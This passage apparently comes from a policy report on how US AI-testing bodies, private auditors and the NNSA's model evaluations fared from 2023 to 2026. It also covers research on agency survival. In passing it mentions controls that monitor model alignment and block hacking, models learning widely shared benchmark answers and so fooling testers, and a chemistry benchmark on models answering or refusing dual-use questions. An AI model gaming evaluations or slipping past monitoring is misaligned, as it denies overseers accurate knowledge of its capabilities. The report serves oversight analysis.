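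The centres' sponsorship seems durable, though a small AI project inside one of them might not be. Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers and University Affiliated Research Centers* (2021) lists the four centres' sponsors as of March 2021, shortly after President Biden took office. All four had the same sponsors in February 2026, under President Trump.

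### Private auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, brings in private auditors. It calls for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), and keep it from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work
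3. an outside check by an "independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words of the text that Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the White House's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary,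 and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The Accord's deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before the company has written the standards the auditor will check. The Accord therefore provides for private auditors without government standards. Mascellino reports that the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards together, and that the text allows for some of the measures to become law eventually.

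The Accord also leaves open who may audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the major risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, use defined criteria and submit their work to outside review. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does have the gaps Desai describes.

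An auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that pays its fee, and a contractor that depends on the Defense Department has a similar reason to avoid upsetting the government. Using both makes sense because they are less likely to overlook the same problem.

### DualChem

The Commerce centre's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, is a small example of divided work. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both good and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

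The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the capacity to build a good test. Scale then ran it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were generally about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

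These results reflect the models' judgement more than the danger. Scale's researchers wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, but a score on a set of questions cannot measure this. Most people who ask how to synthesise a protein have a good reason, so a model that refused every such question would be safer but much less useful.

DualChem shows that a small office can get a substantial test without hiring a large staff. The partnership also survived two changes to the centre's name. But it took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, a long time in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

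Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, but that Scale could "easily" build similar tests in other fields. Scale presumably wants that work, and it has ties to the industry it tests, since Meta bought a 49% stake in it in June 2025. The centre would need enough experts of its own to notice if a test favoured a particular company.

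### Duplication, delay and unclear responsibility

If several bodies test models, they will repeat some of each other's work. To avoid this in a related field, Executive Order 14409 has the Treasury set up a clearinghouse so that agencies and companies do not all scan the same software for flaws. But some duplication is useful in model testing. Fenkell warns that models learn the answers to widely distributed tests, so two agencies with separate secret tests are less likely to be fooled than two that share one.

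Handovers are a more serious drawback because the government gets a covered model at most 30 days before the company's partners do. If the NSA needed a week to prepare and a contractor needed three weeks to test, hardly any time would be left to settle a disagreement. Each additional body with a copy of the model also gives spies another place where they could steal it.

Divided work can also make it unclear who is responsible. The order has three lead agencies and several others in consulting roles. The White House added the Commerce Department to the consultation chain only after the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the group as led by the NSA, although the order ranks none of the three lead agencies above the others. The August briefing for AI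 companies was an attempt to end their confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). If a dangerous model got through, each agency could plausibly blame another. One agency should therefore make the final decision, and the others should be able to put their objections on record.

### Shared points of failure

The calculation with three testers assumed that they fail independently. If there were a 10% chance that all three lost access to the model at once, the chance of missing a dangerous model would rise from 0.8% to 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008), even if one alarm is enough. A fourth or fifth tester would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from this shared failure.

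This could easily happen, because all three designs depend on companies voluntarily handing over their models or records. A company that quarrelled with the government could stop cooperating with the Commerce centre, the NSA and the NSA's contractor on the same day. Published open-weight models are the only exception.

The White House is another shared point of failure. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director, Jay Clayton, also coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs Stan lists, took over the Defense Department's research and engineering office in 2025. That office sponsors three of the four centres that Liu proposes as assessors. By November, the Commerce centre's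 staff were also reporting informally to a White House office. A few officials could therefore influence the hub, the security agency, its assessors and the terms of the private audits.

They could not disable everything overnight, because Lincoln Laboratory would keep its staff and the auditors would keep their contracts with the companies. But real redundancy requires bodies with different sponsors and different legal foundations, and at least one of them must be able to get models without relying on a company's goodwill. UK AISI meets part of this standard because no American president can close it, but it too needs the companies' consent to test unreleased models.

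## What happened to each institution from 2023 to 2026

The Commerce centre, the NNSA and the NSA had all begun working on AI security by the time Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. All three have been under the same president since, so we can compare how much of their staff, tools, access to models and legal authority they have each kept.

### The mandates of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 divided the early work between the Commerce and Energy departments. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for dangerous skills, especially in cybersecurity and biology. The Energy Secretary also had 270 days to plan tools for measuring whether a model's answers could contribute to nuclear, chemical, biological or energy-security threats. The order provided no new money, so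 the department could build the tools only as far as its existing funds allowed.

The order also told the Commerce Department to demand information from AI companies, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to report on their training runs, red-teaming results and how they protected their models' weights. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Hawley and Blumenthal later used in their bill. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

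Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Companies had to describe their models to the government but did not have to hand them over, so they could still choose whether to give testers access.

The national security memorandum that the White House (2024) issued on 24 October 2024, known as NSM-25, was more specific. It gave the testing bodies these deadlines, among others:

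| Body | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of models' skill at cyberattacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Seek to be able to run rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks, including with Restricted Data | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it | 22 April 2025 |
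| Commerce centre | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release | 22 April 2025 |
| Energy Department | Set up a pilot project for classified tests on chemical and biological threats | 21 July 2025 |

The memorandum made the Commerce centre the hub of the system. Other agencies had to send the centre their test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy allowed, and the centre would pass any warnings to the developer. The centre was also to build an "enduring capability" to lead unclassified tests of every major risk except nuclear risk, which the memorandum reserved for the Energy Department.

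NNSA received the more detailed instructions. It had to develop automated tests and a system for experts to red-team models by hand, and to work out how to move a company's model into a secure facility quickly and legally. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), NNSA would do the nuclear tests for the whole government. By then its experts had been red-teaming Claude for six months, so the memorandum partly made official what they were already doing.

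Biden signed the memorandum 88 days before he left office, and the shortest deadline for any of this testing was 120 days, so whether the agencies did the work depended on the next administration.

### What was left after January 2025

Trump rescinded the 2023 order on his first day. This removed the basis for the companies' duty to report and for the instruction to the Energy Secretary to build testing tools. He soon signed another order that, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), directed senior officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

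NSM-25 stayed in force for another 16 months, so the Commerce centre and NNSA both kept a written presidential mandate from the same document through 2025. This weakens one argument for housing AI expertise in security institutions. NNSA's work with Anthropic continued under Trump, but the instruction to do such work was still in force, so we can't conclude that the nuclear mission would have protected the work without that instruction.

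Trump replaced NSM-25 in early June 2026, a few days after signing the executive order on cyber testing. In a fact sheet, the White House dismissed the old memorandum as outdated and said it burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates". The new one, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly and ensuring that no company can switch it off. It calls for standard testing methods, but these come from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence and are for national security uses.

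The public text of the new memorandum names neither NNSA nor the Commerce Department. Its addressees include the Energy Secretary but not the Commerce Secretary, and nothing in the text replaces the earlier instruction to test models for nuclear risks. The memorandum called for a classified annex by early September, which might contain such an instruction, so outsiders cannot tell whether NNSA still has a presidential mandate for this work.

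Klare sees the two directives of June 2026 as a turn towards a more cautious approach to AI. This seems right for the NSA, which gained the authority to decide which models count as covered frontier models. It seems less right for the Commerce centre and NNSA, because the presidential memorandum that had given them their most explicit testing duties ended the same week.

### Leadership and staff at the Commerce centre

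The centre began in November 2023 as a new office inside NIST. Within a year it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had convened TRAINS. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after the change of president. The same month, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, including many at the centre.

Probationary employees are usually in their first year or two in a job and are the easiest federal employees to dismiss. New offices have an unusually high share of them, so a cut that looks neutral across the government can damage those offices most. It is unclear how many people the centre lost in 2025.

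Its present size is also uncertain. The software trade group that complained about its funding said UK AISI had ten times as many staff as the centre. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which would give the centre about a dozen, but the trade group used a round number and may have been counting all employees. Even if the true figure is three times as high, losing a few experienced people would matter a great deal.

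The June 2025 renaming removed the word "Safety" from the centre's name. According to Axios, people expected the centre to move from AI safety to speeding up the use of AI. It nevertheless continued to test models, and its daily work changed less than its name and official purpose, at least at first.

Its worst year for leadership was 2026, well after the change of president. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but Burns was out after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the department had changed its plan and picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

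According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, *The Washington Post* gave a less flattering explanation, reporting that the White House had Burns removed after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Both accounts could be true, since the department may have changed its plan because the White House objected. The centre lost a director who had worked at two of the companies whose models it tests.

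Fall held the post for about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, and the department named Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as acting head. Raman had to run the centre along with the rest of NIST. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

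The White House was meanwhile gaining control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it about six months earlier, which would have been around April. The two were Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent on 26 June after reports of a halt to the centre's publications, is addressed to them and not to Lutnick, which suggests that some in Congress knew of their role.

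By 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to unnamed officials cited by Reuters. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Neither the White House nor the department had commented when Reuters published the story. An Associated Press article of 8 November supports part of it, citing two former officials who said the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its own offices. The article does not establish whether the three had moved.

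Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That might well be true while this president is interested in AI. But the three officials might do more good there in 2027 and be gone in 2029, because White House offices change their leaders and many of their staff when a new president arrives. The White House therefore seems a poor place to keep expertise that should outlast an administration.

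The third name, CAISSI, is less significant than the second because nobody singled out the centre for a new purpose. The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) reports that the order of 29 September applied to all federal agencies, and that companies such as Salesforce renamed products without being told to.

The centre's agreements with developers rose from two to five during the same period, and its interagency group, TRAINS, grew from a handful of departments to more than ten agencies. One reason may be that companies wanted a single government contact and did not much mind who the centre's director was.

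The future of TRAINS is somewhat uncertain. When NIST announced the taskforce, it presented it as carrying out the approach directed by the 2024 memorandum. The figure of more than ten agencies dates from 4 May 2026, a month before Trump replaced that memorandum. The agencies can still cooperate, but the 2024 instruction to share their results with the centre is no longer in force.

### Dismissals, furloughs and AI testing at NNSA

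On 13 February 2025, weeks after the new administration took office, the Energy Department began dismissing NNSA's probationary employees. The press reported that more than 300 of the agency's fewer than 2,000 federal employees were dismissed, while the department acknowledged fewer than 50. Within days NNSA withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals. It had trouble reaching some of the people it wanted back because they had already lost access to their work email.

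The nuclear mission did not prevent the dismissals, but it probably helped reverse them, because members of Congress and the public could easily see the danger of losing people who look after nuclear weapons. Dismissals at a small office that tests chatbots might not cause the same alarm. If NNSA had dismissed only its AI testers, the public might not have found out.

A second interruption came during the government shutdown that autumn. On 20 October 2025 NNSA put about 1,400 federal employees on unpaid leave and kept fewer than 400 at work. This was its first furlough of federal staff over a lapse in funding. The furlough did not include the contractors' employees at the weapons laboratories, although a longer shutdown could have used up the money that paid them. The shutdown ended on 12 November.

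The dismissals and the furlough affected the federal officials who supervise the laboratories. Most of the scientists who design and maintain the weapons work for contractors, and the contractor model can protect them from such events. But some of NNSA's AI work also needs federal officials to sign agreements with companies, decide what information the companies may receive and approve the spending. If the official who must approve a new test is dismissed or furloughed, a laboratory could be unable to start it even with all its weapons designers still employed.

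Laboratory staff employed by contractors can also lose their jobs when a president's priorities change. In May 2025 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado laid off 114 people, while the administration wanted to spend much less on renewable energy. The layoffs are weak evidence about AI testing, because that laboratory does not work on nuclear weapons and was not a founding member of TRAINS.

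NNSA's AI testing continued through most of this. Its pilot programme with Anthropic, which began under Biden, ended in the month of the dismissals, but the two then developed the classifier together. Anthropic still described NNSA as its partner for nuclear testing in February 2026.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that security institutions last. The programme survived the change of president, the loss of Biden's executive order and the February dismissals, and it produced something that Anthropic could use. What happened after that is less clear. By September 2026, the section on nuclear testing had disappeared from Anthropic's system card, and NSM-25 was gone too. NNSA may have continued the tests without publicity, moved on to other companies' models or stopped.

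The programme also had advantages that another might lack. It needed only one company and apparently a small group of experts, and its costs must have been tiny beside the NNSA's budget of more than $20 billion a year. A new administration looking for savings or for traces of Biden's AI policy could have overlooked it. The Commerce centre was harder to miss because it had "AI Safety" in its name and a public website.

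### The NSA, CISA and the intelligence director's office

On 3 April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, the director of the NSA. Wendy Noble, the agency's civilian deputy director, also lost her post. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls this a "politically motivated purge" and warns that it could make AI testing harder for the agency to coordinate. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that often criticises the administration, acknowledges that the NSA has largely escaped steep staff cuts.

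The agency's technical staff could presumably continue their work under a new director, but that director could ignore their assessment. Since June 2026 the director has personally decided which models count as covered frontier models, and a president who can dismiss the director at will can also choose who makes that decision.

CISA did much worse. The Brennan Center reports that the agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. It has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. Yet the administration gave CISA a leading role in AI testing after removing many of the people it would need for the work.

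CISA is hard to place in the comparison because it is a civilian agency with a security mission. It protects the country's computer systems, but it is part of the Department of Homeland Security and does not do defence, intelligence or nuclear weapons work. Its losses are therefore better evidence that civilian agencies are vulnerable even when they work on security, though supporters of a civilian institute could use them to argue that a security mission is no protection.

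The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, is a security institution, and its losses were even larger. It had about 2,000 people in January 2025 and about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, a fall of roughly 35%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. By July it had little more than half its January 2025 staff.

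Officials said that the office's counterterrorism centre had not lost much in the cuts. But the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments of subjects such as the origins of COVID-19 and foreign interference in elections, lost about 20 people, including the senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. Trump had often dismissed the intelligence agencies' analysis. Like the council, AI testers may have to give the White House unwelcome findings.

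The government can keep expertise even when an office shrinks. Many of the people who left the office were on loan from the CIA and other agencies and went back to them. The same could happen to TRAINS if the Commerce centre closed. Its chemists and codebreakers would still have jobs but would no longer work together on AI.

### The institutions compared

The table compares the three main testing bodies on the four parts of expertise.

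| | Commerce centre | NNSA and the weapons laboratories | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Unknown number of departures; two directors gone in 2026; no permanent leader in November | Most of the February 2025 dismissals reversed; about 1,400 federal staff furloughed that October; number of AI testers unknown | Director and deputy removed in April 2025; few reported staff cuts |
| Tools | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; chemistry benchmark with Scale | Classifier with Anthropic in August 2025; new secure cloud system in June 2026 | Classified cyber benchmark, contents secret |
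| Access to models | Agreements with five developers, up from two | Red-teaming of Anthropic's models from April 2024; current status unclear | Voluntary access since 2026; no published list of participants |
| Authority | Both of Biden's mandates gone; consulting role in cyber testing | Both of Biden's mandates gone; possible replacement in a classified annex | Biden's mandate replaced by a stronger one in June 2026 |

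The Commerce centre clearly had the most trouble keeping leaders, and the NSA gained the most authority. The centre signed more agreements for access to models under Trump than under Biden, which is the main surprise for anyone who expects a civilian body to weaken under a hostile or indifferent president. NNSA had a serious shock in February 2025 but recovered quickly, and its known AI work continued.

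Security institutions may be more durable, but there has been only one change of president since this testing began, and both the centre and NNSA's programme survived it. Suppose that NNSA's programme had a 90% chance of surviving and the centre a 60% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both would survive is 54% (0.9 × 0.6). If each had a 75% chance instead, it would be 56% (0.75 × 0.75). Both surviving is almost equally likely in either case, so survival alone gives little reason to favour one case over the other.

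The details are more useful, but they come from a few institutions that differ in many ways besides their mission. The Commerce centre was new, small and closely associated with Biden. The NSA dates from 1952 and NNSA from 2000, and both are far larger. A large, long-established civilian agency might have kept its AI testers as well as NNSA did, and a new intelligence office with a dozen staff might have lost its testers.

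Staff losses are also easier to see at the Commerce centre than at the intelligence agencies. When the Commerce centre loses a director, reporters know within hours. The exact size of the intelligence agencies' workforces is classified, so the public might never find out if the NSA lost half of its AI testers. Even public statements about these workforces can mislead. In June 2026 Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed an assurance from the acting Director of National Intelligence that a "small handful" of front-office staff were leaving, and said that around 45 or 50 career officers were returning to their own agencies. Data that the administration gave Congress in July showed that the director's office had lost about 200 people since 1 June. The public learned this only because people with access to the figures spoke to a reporter.

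## Whether a security mission or a legal foundation protects an agency

The weapons laboratories look safer than the Commerce centre, but they differ from it in many ways besides their mission. They are much older and larger, and they work for an agency that Congress created by law. Contractors employ their staff, and members of Congress from their states want to keep the jobs. To find out which of these differences protects an institution, we need to compare many agencies, including those that no longer exist. Political scientists have tried this since the 1970s, with very different results.

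### How often agencies end

In a 1976 study of whether government organisations are immortal, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 421 agencies on the two lists had ended. Those 27 were about 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923, according to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*.

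Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Lewis used the government's official directory to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%.

The results differ mainly because Kaufman compared lists from two dates, which left out every agency that opened and closed in between, such as one that lasted from 1935 to 1943. There were many of these. Boin and colleagues traced 63 organisations that began between 1933 and 1936, during President Roosevelt's New Deal, and about half of them lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, many of which did the oldest and most basic work of government, and admitted that the sample favoured survivors.

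Researchers compare such figures using the hazard rate, the chance that an agency will end in a given year if it has survived until then. Losing 15% of agencies over 50 years is a hazard rate of about 0.3% a year. Lewis's 251 endings occurred over 6,550 combined years of agency life, a rate of 3.8% a year, or about twelve times as high.

The result also depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone was not enough, so the Commerce centre would still count as surviving under its third name. *Organizational Demography* describes a stricter view, in which even a change of name can end one form of an organisation and begin another, because it shows that politicians are in control. On that view, the removal of "Safety" from the centre's name in June 2025 was a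 partial ending.

### What raises or lowers the risk

Lewis attributes many of the endings to politics. Opponents who fail to prevent an agency's creation may try to close it once they have the power. An agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. For example, an agency with a 4% yearly risk under a president of the same party would have a 6.7% risk under one from a different party, and its chance of ending within a four-year term would rise from 15% to 24%.

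The risk also roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and it more than tripled when full control passed from one party to the other. The Commerce centre began under a Democratic president and a Republican House, and Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers since January 2025. Lewis's model multiplies the effects, so the centre's yearly risk would have risen to about 3.3 times (1.67 × 2) what it was under Biden, which makes its survival a little more impressive than it looks.

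An agency's risk of being closed also changes with age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) argues that the risk should start low, rise and then fall, whereas the traditional view was that it is highest for new agencies and falls as they gain allies. On Carpenter and Lewis's account, politicians first have to find out whether an agency is any good. They learn this mostly from rare events such as scandals and failures, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, so they tend to wait.

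Data on 395 of the agencies created since 1946 broadly fit this pattern. It is uncertain when the risk peaks, because Carpenter and Lewis put the peak at five years in one part of their article and 12 in another. The Commerce centre will turn five in November 2028, two months before the next presidential inauguration, so the years when it is most at risk may still be ahead.

A statute seems to protect an agency. In Lewis's data, agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those the executive branch created. Carpenter and Lewis found that executive orders gave the weakest protection. Their estimates imply that, compared with agencies that began with an executive order, the yearly risk of ending was about 65% lower for agencies with a statute and about a third lower for those that began with a departmental order. This makes sense, because a president can cancel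 an executive order by signing another, but only Congress can repeal a law.

The New Deal organisations that Congress created by law lasted an average of 36.9 years, while those that began with an executive or departmental order lasted 8.5. But neither origin had a statistically significant effect once Boin and colleagues took other differences into account. Only eight of the organisations began with such an order, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. A statute may also partly reflect existing support, since Congress passes one only when a majority wants it.

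Democrats created the New Deal organisations and also closed 83% of those that ended. Some, such as those that gave relief to the unemployed, had finished their work. Supporters of an AI testing centre could likewise end it by merging it into something larger.

None of these studies tests whether a security mission protects an agency, but a few cases suggest that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. In the 1990s Republicans tried to abolish the Departments of Energy, Commerce and Education. All three survived, although only Energy was responsible for nuclear weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had a security mission but ceased to be a separate agency in 1999, when the State Department absorbed its functions, as Lewis (2004) notes in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. War does not protect agencies in general either.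 In Lewis's earlier data, agencies' hazard rate was roughly two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to fight.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a strong legal foundation and no security mission. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to get advice on new technology without relying on the president's experts. The law gave it a board divided equally between the parties and between the chambers, and let the director serve for up to six years. In just over two decades the office produced about 750 reports and other documents. In its last full year it had a budget of $21.3 million and could employ up to 143 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

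In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), apart from $3.6 million to close it down. Congress did not repeal the statute that established OTA, and it was still in force in 2020, so by then the office had existed on paper for about 25 years without staff. A federal agency usually needs one law that authorises it and another, passed each year, that funds it. OTA's bipartisan design did not protect it once the majority refused to pass the funding law.

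Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, argues that Congress chose to close the Office of Technology Assessment because it had a tiny budget, low political visibility and no constituency. Critics also complained that its reports were slow, sometimes biased and too similar to other agencies' work. The small budget alone probably does not explain the closure. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) notes that recent research has found that budget size has only a very small effect on whether an agency survives, and argues that its perceived size also matters.

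Allies may protect an agency more than a security mission or a legal foundation does. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares OTA with three other agencies that Congress tried to close. OTA ended, as did the two agencies that regulated airlines and surface transport. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article partly credits to an active network of supporters. Four cases cannot prove much, but they fit the idea that the laboratories are safe partly because so many people depend on them for work.

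The House bill to give the Commerce centre a legal basis would authorise $20 million a year, which is close to OTA's last full budget before adjusting for inflation. OTA's history suggests that the law would protect the centre better from a hostile president than from a hostile Congress. The centre has allies that OTA lacked, such as OpenAI, but they might support it less if it published findings that hurt their products.

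### INESIA in France

France has tried nearly the reverse, a security home without a separate legal foundation. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025 under the secretariat that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. The institute's four members are the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The government brought them together "without creating a new legal structure", according to Campus France, which promotes French universities abroad.

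The members have continued to work on AI evaluation. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that by August 2026 ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess systems that use AI and was looking for a contractor to give a second opinion on its approach. In September Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) presents the programme as part of Inria's own mission and of France 2030, a national investment plan, and does not mention INESIA.

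The security secretariat has therefore not moved all the work into a defence institution, and at least some of the new money has gone to a civilian research body. If a future government dropped INESIA, its members could all continue separately, much as the members of TRAINS could. INESIA is still weak evidence that a security home protects an agency. It is less than two years old, and the presidential election due in 2027 will be a much harder test.

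### A lasting host and a programme inside it

Comparing a weapons laboratory with the Commerce centre is slightly unfair, because the laboratory is an institution that hosts programmes, while the centre is a programme within NIST. NIST dates from 1901 and is older than any of the weapons laboratories. It would be fairer to compare the laboratories with NIST, since all have lasted for generations, or NNSA's AI testing with the centre, since neither has its own statute.

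A programme survives only if its host survives and decides to keep it. Suppose an independent institute has the average risk of ending in Lewis's data, 3.8% a year. Its chance of lasting ten years is about 68% (0.962^10). Now suppose a laboratory has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, but its AI programme has a separate 3.8% yearly risk of ending. The programme's chance of lasting ten years is about 67% (0.99 × 0.68). The laboratory's durability helps only if it also lowers the programme's own risk.

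A national laboratory might protect a testing programme, because it can give testers other work when a project loses its funding, bring them back later, and keep the secure computers running for other purposes in the meantime. Obscurity may have protected NNSA's programme in 2025, but it also makes a small programme easy to end, since a laboratory director could reassign five people without a vote in Congress or any news coverage.

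The research cannot settle whether a security mission or a legal foundation protects the national laboratories or the AI programmes inside them, because Lewis's data cover neither. Lewis left out programmes too small to appear in the government's directory, as well as research institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which a contractor runs for the government much as other contractors run the national laboratories.

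The table shows how the American bodies would stand at the next presidential inauguration if nothing changed before then.

| | Legal basis | Age in January 2029 | What it would take to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory | Energy Department contract, for work that Congress has required by law | 76 to 85 years | A decision to close it, probably against strong opposition in Congress |
| NNSA's AI testing | No statute; possibly a mandate in a classified annex | Nearly 5 years | A decision within NNSA, perhaps without an announcement |
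| NSA's cyber benchmark | Executive order | About 2½ years | A president's signature |
| Commerce centre | Decision of the Commerce Department; no statute | Just over 5 years | A decision by the Commerce Secretary |

The last three resemble one another much more than they resemble the laboratory. President Truman created the NSA by directive, not statute, so an institution can become permanent without starting from a law. But the NSA's permanence does not make its benchmark permanent. If a new president rescinded the order that lets the NSA's director designate covered models, the director would lose that authority and companies might stop sharing unreleased models, though the agency would keep its hackers and could still test any model it could obtain.

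A statute for the AI testing programme itself would probably protect it from a change of president better than moving it to an older host would. The ATOMIC Act would give NNSA's testing a statutory basis, and the House bill would do the same for the Commerce centre.

### Whether the skill survives

The studies record whether an organisation still exists, which can be a poor guide to whether anyone can still do its work. They count the National Biological Service as having ended, although the US Geological Survey took over most of its staff and functions in the 1990s. They would also count an agency as surviving if it lost all its AI testers but kept its name and its other duties.

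Carpenter and Lewis point out that the government often closes agencies but usually passes their work to someone else. The new staff may have to learn it from the beginning. In 2002, Congress began asking the Government Accountability Office to take up technology assessment, seven years after defunding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). By 2019 the new unit had 49 analysts and planned to grow to 140, about as many people as OTA was allowed to employ when it closed.

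## How weapons laboratories kept expertise after nuclear testing stopped

The United States carried out the last of its 1,054 nuclear tests on 23 September 1992, when scientists from Los Alamos set off a device called Divider under the Nevada desert. Since then the weapons laboratories have had to keep ageing weapons reliable without setting one off, and to train people who have never seen a nuclear explosion to do this work.

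The weapons laboratories' programme for keeping their expertise without nuclear testing, stockpile stewardship, is the strongest precedent for preserving a skill after its main practice has stopped. It has continued through five changes of president, each of which also changed the party in power. But during the same years, the nuclear complex lost much of its ability to make two essential parts of a weapon. The difference between these cases can help anyone deciding where to keep AI testers.

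### How a test trained designers

In the late 1980s, designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, called codes, to predict how a weapon would explode. One designer told the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi that the codes explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only 50%. MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore.

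Boosting, which strengthens a hydrogen bomb's first stage with fusion fuel, was especially hard to predict. The first stage, or primary, is a small atomic bomb that ignites the second stage, or secondary. The fusion fuel in the primary reacts only once the explosion has begun, so laboratory experiments cannot easily reproduce the process. If boosting is too weak, the secondary may not ignite, and the bomb will be many times less powerful than intended.

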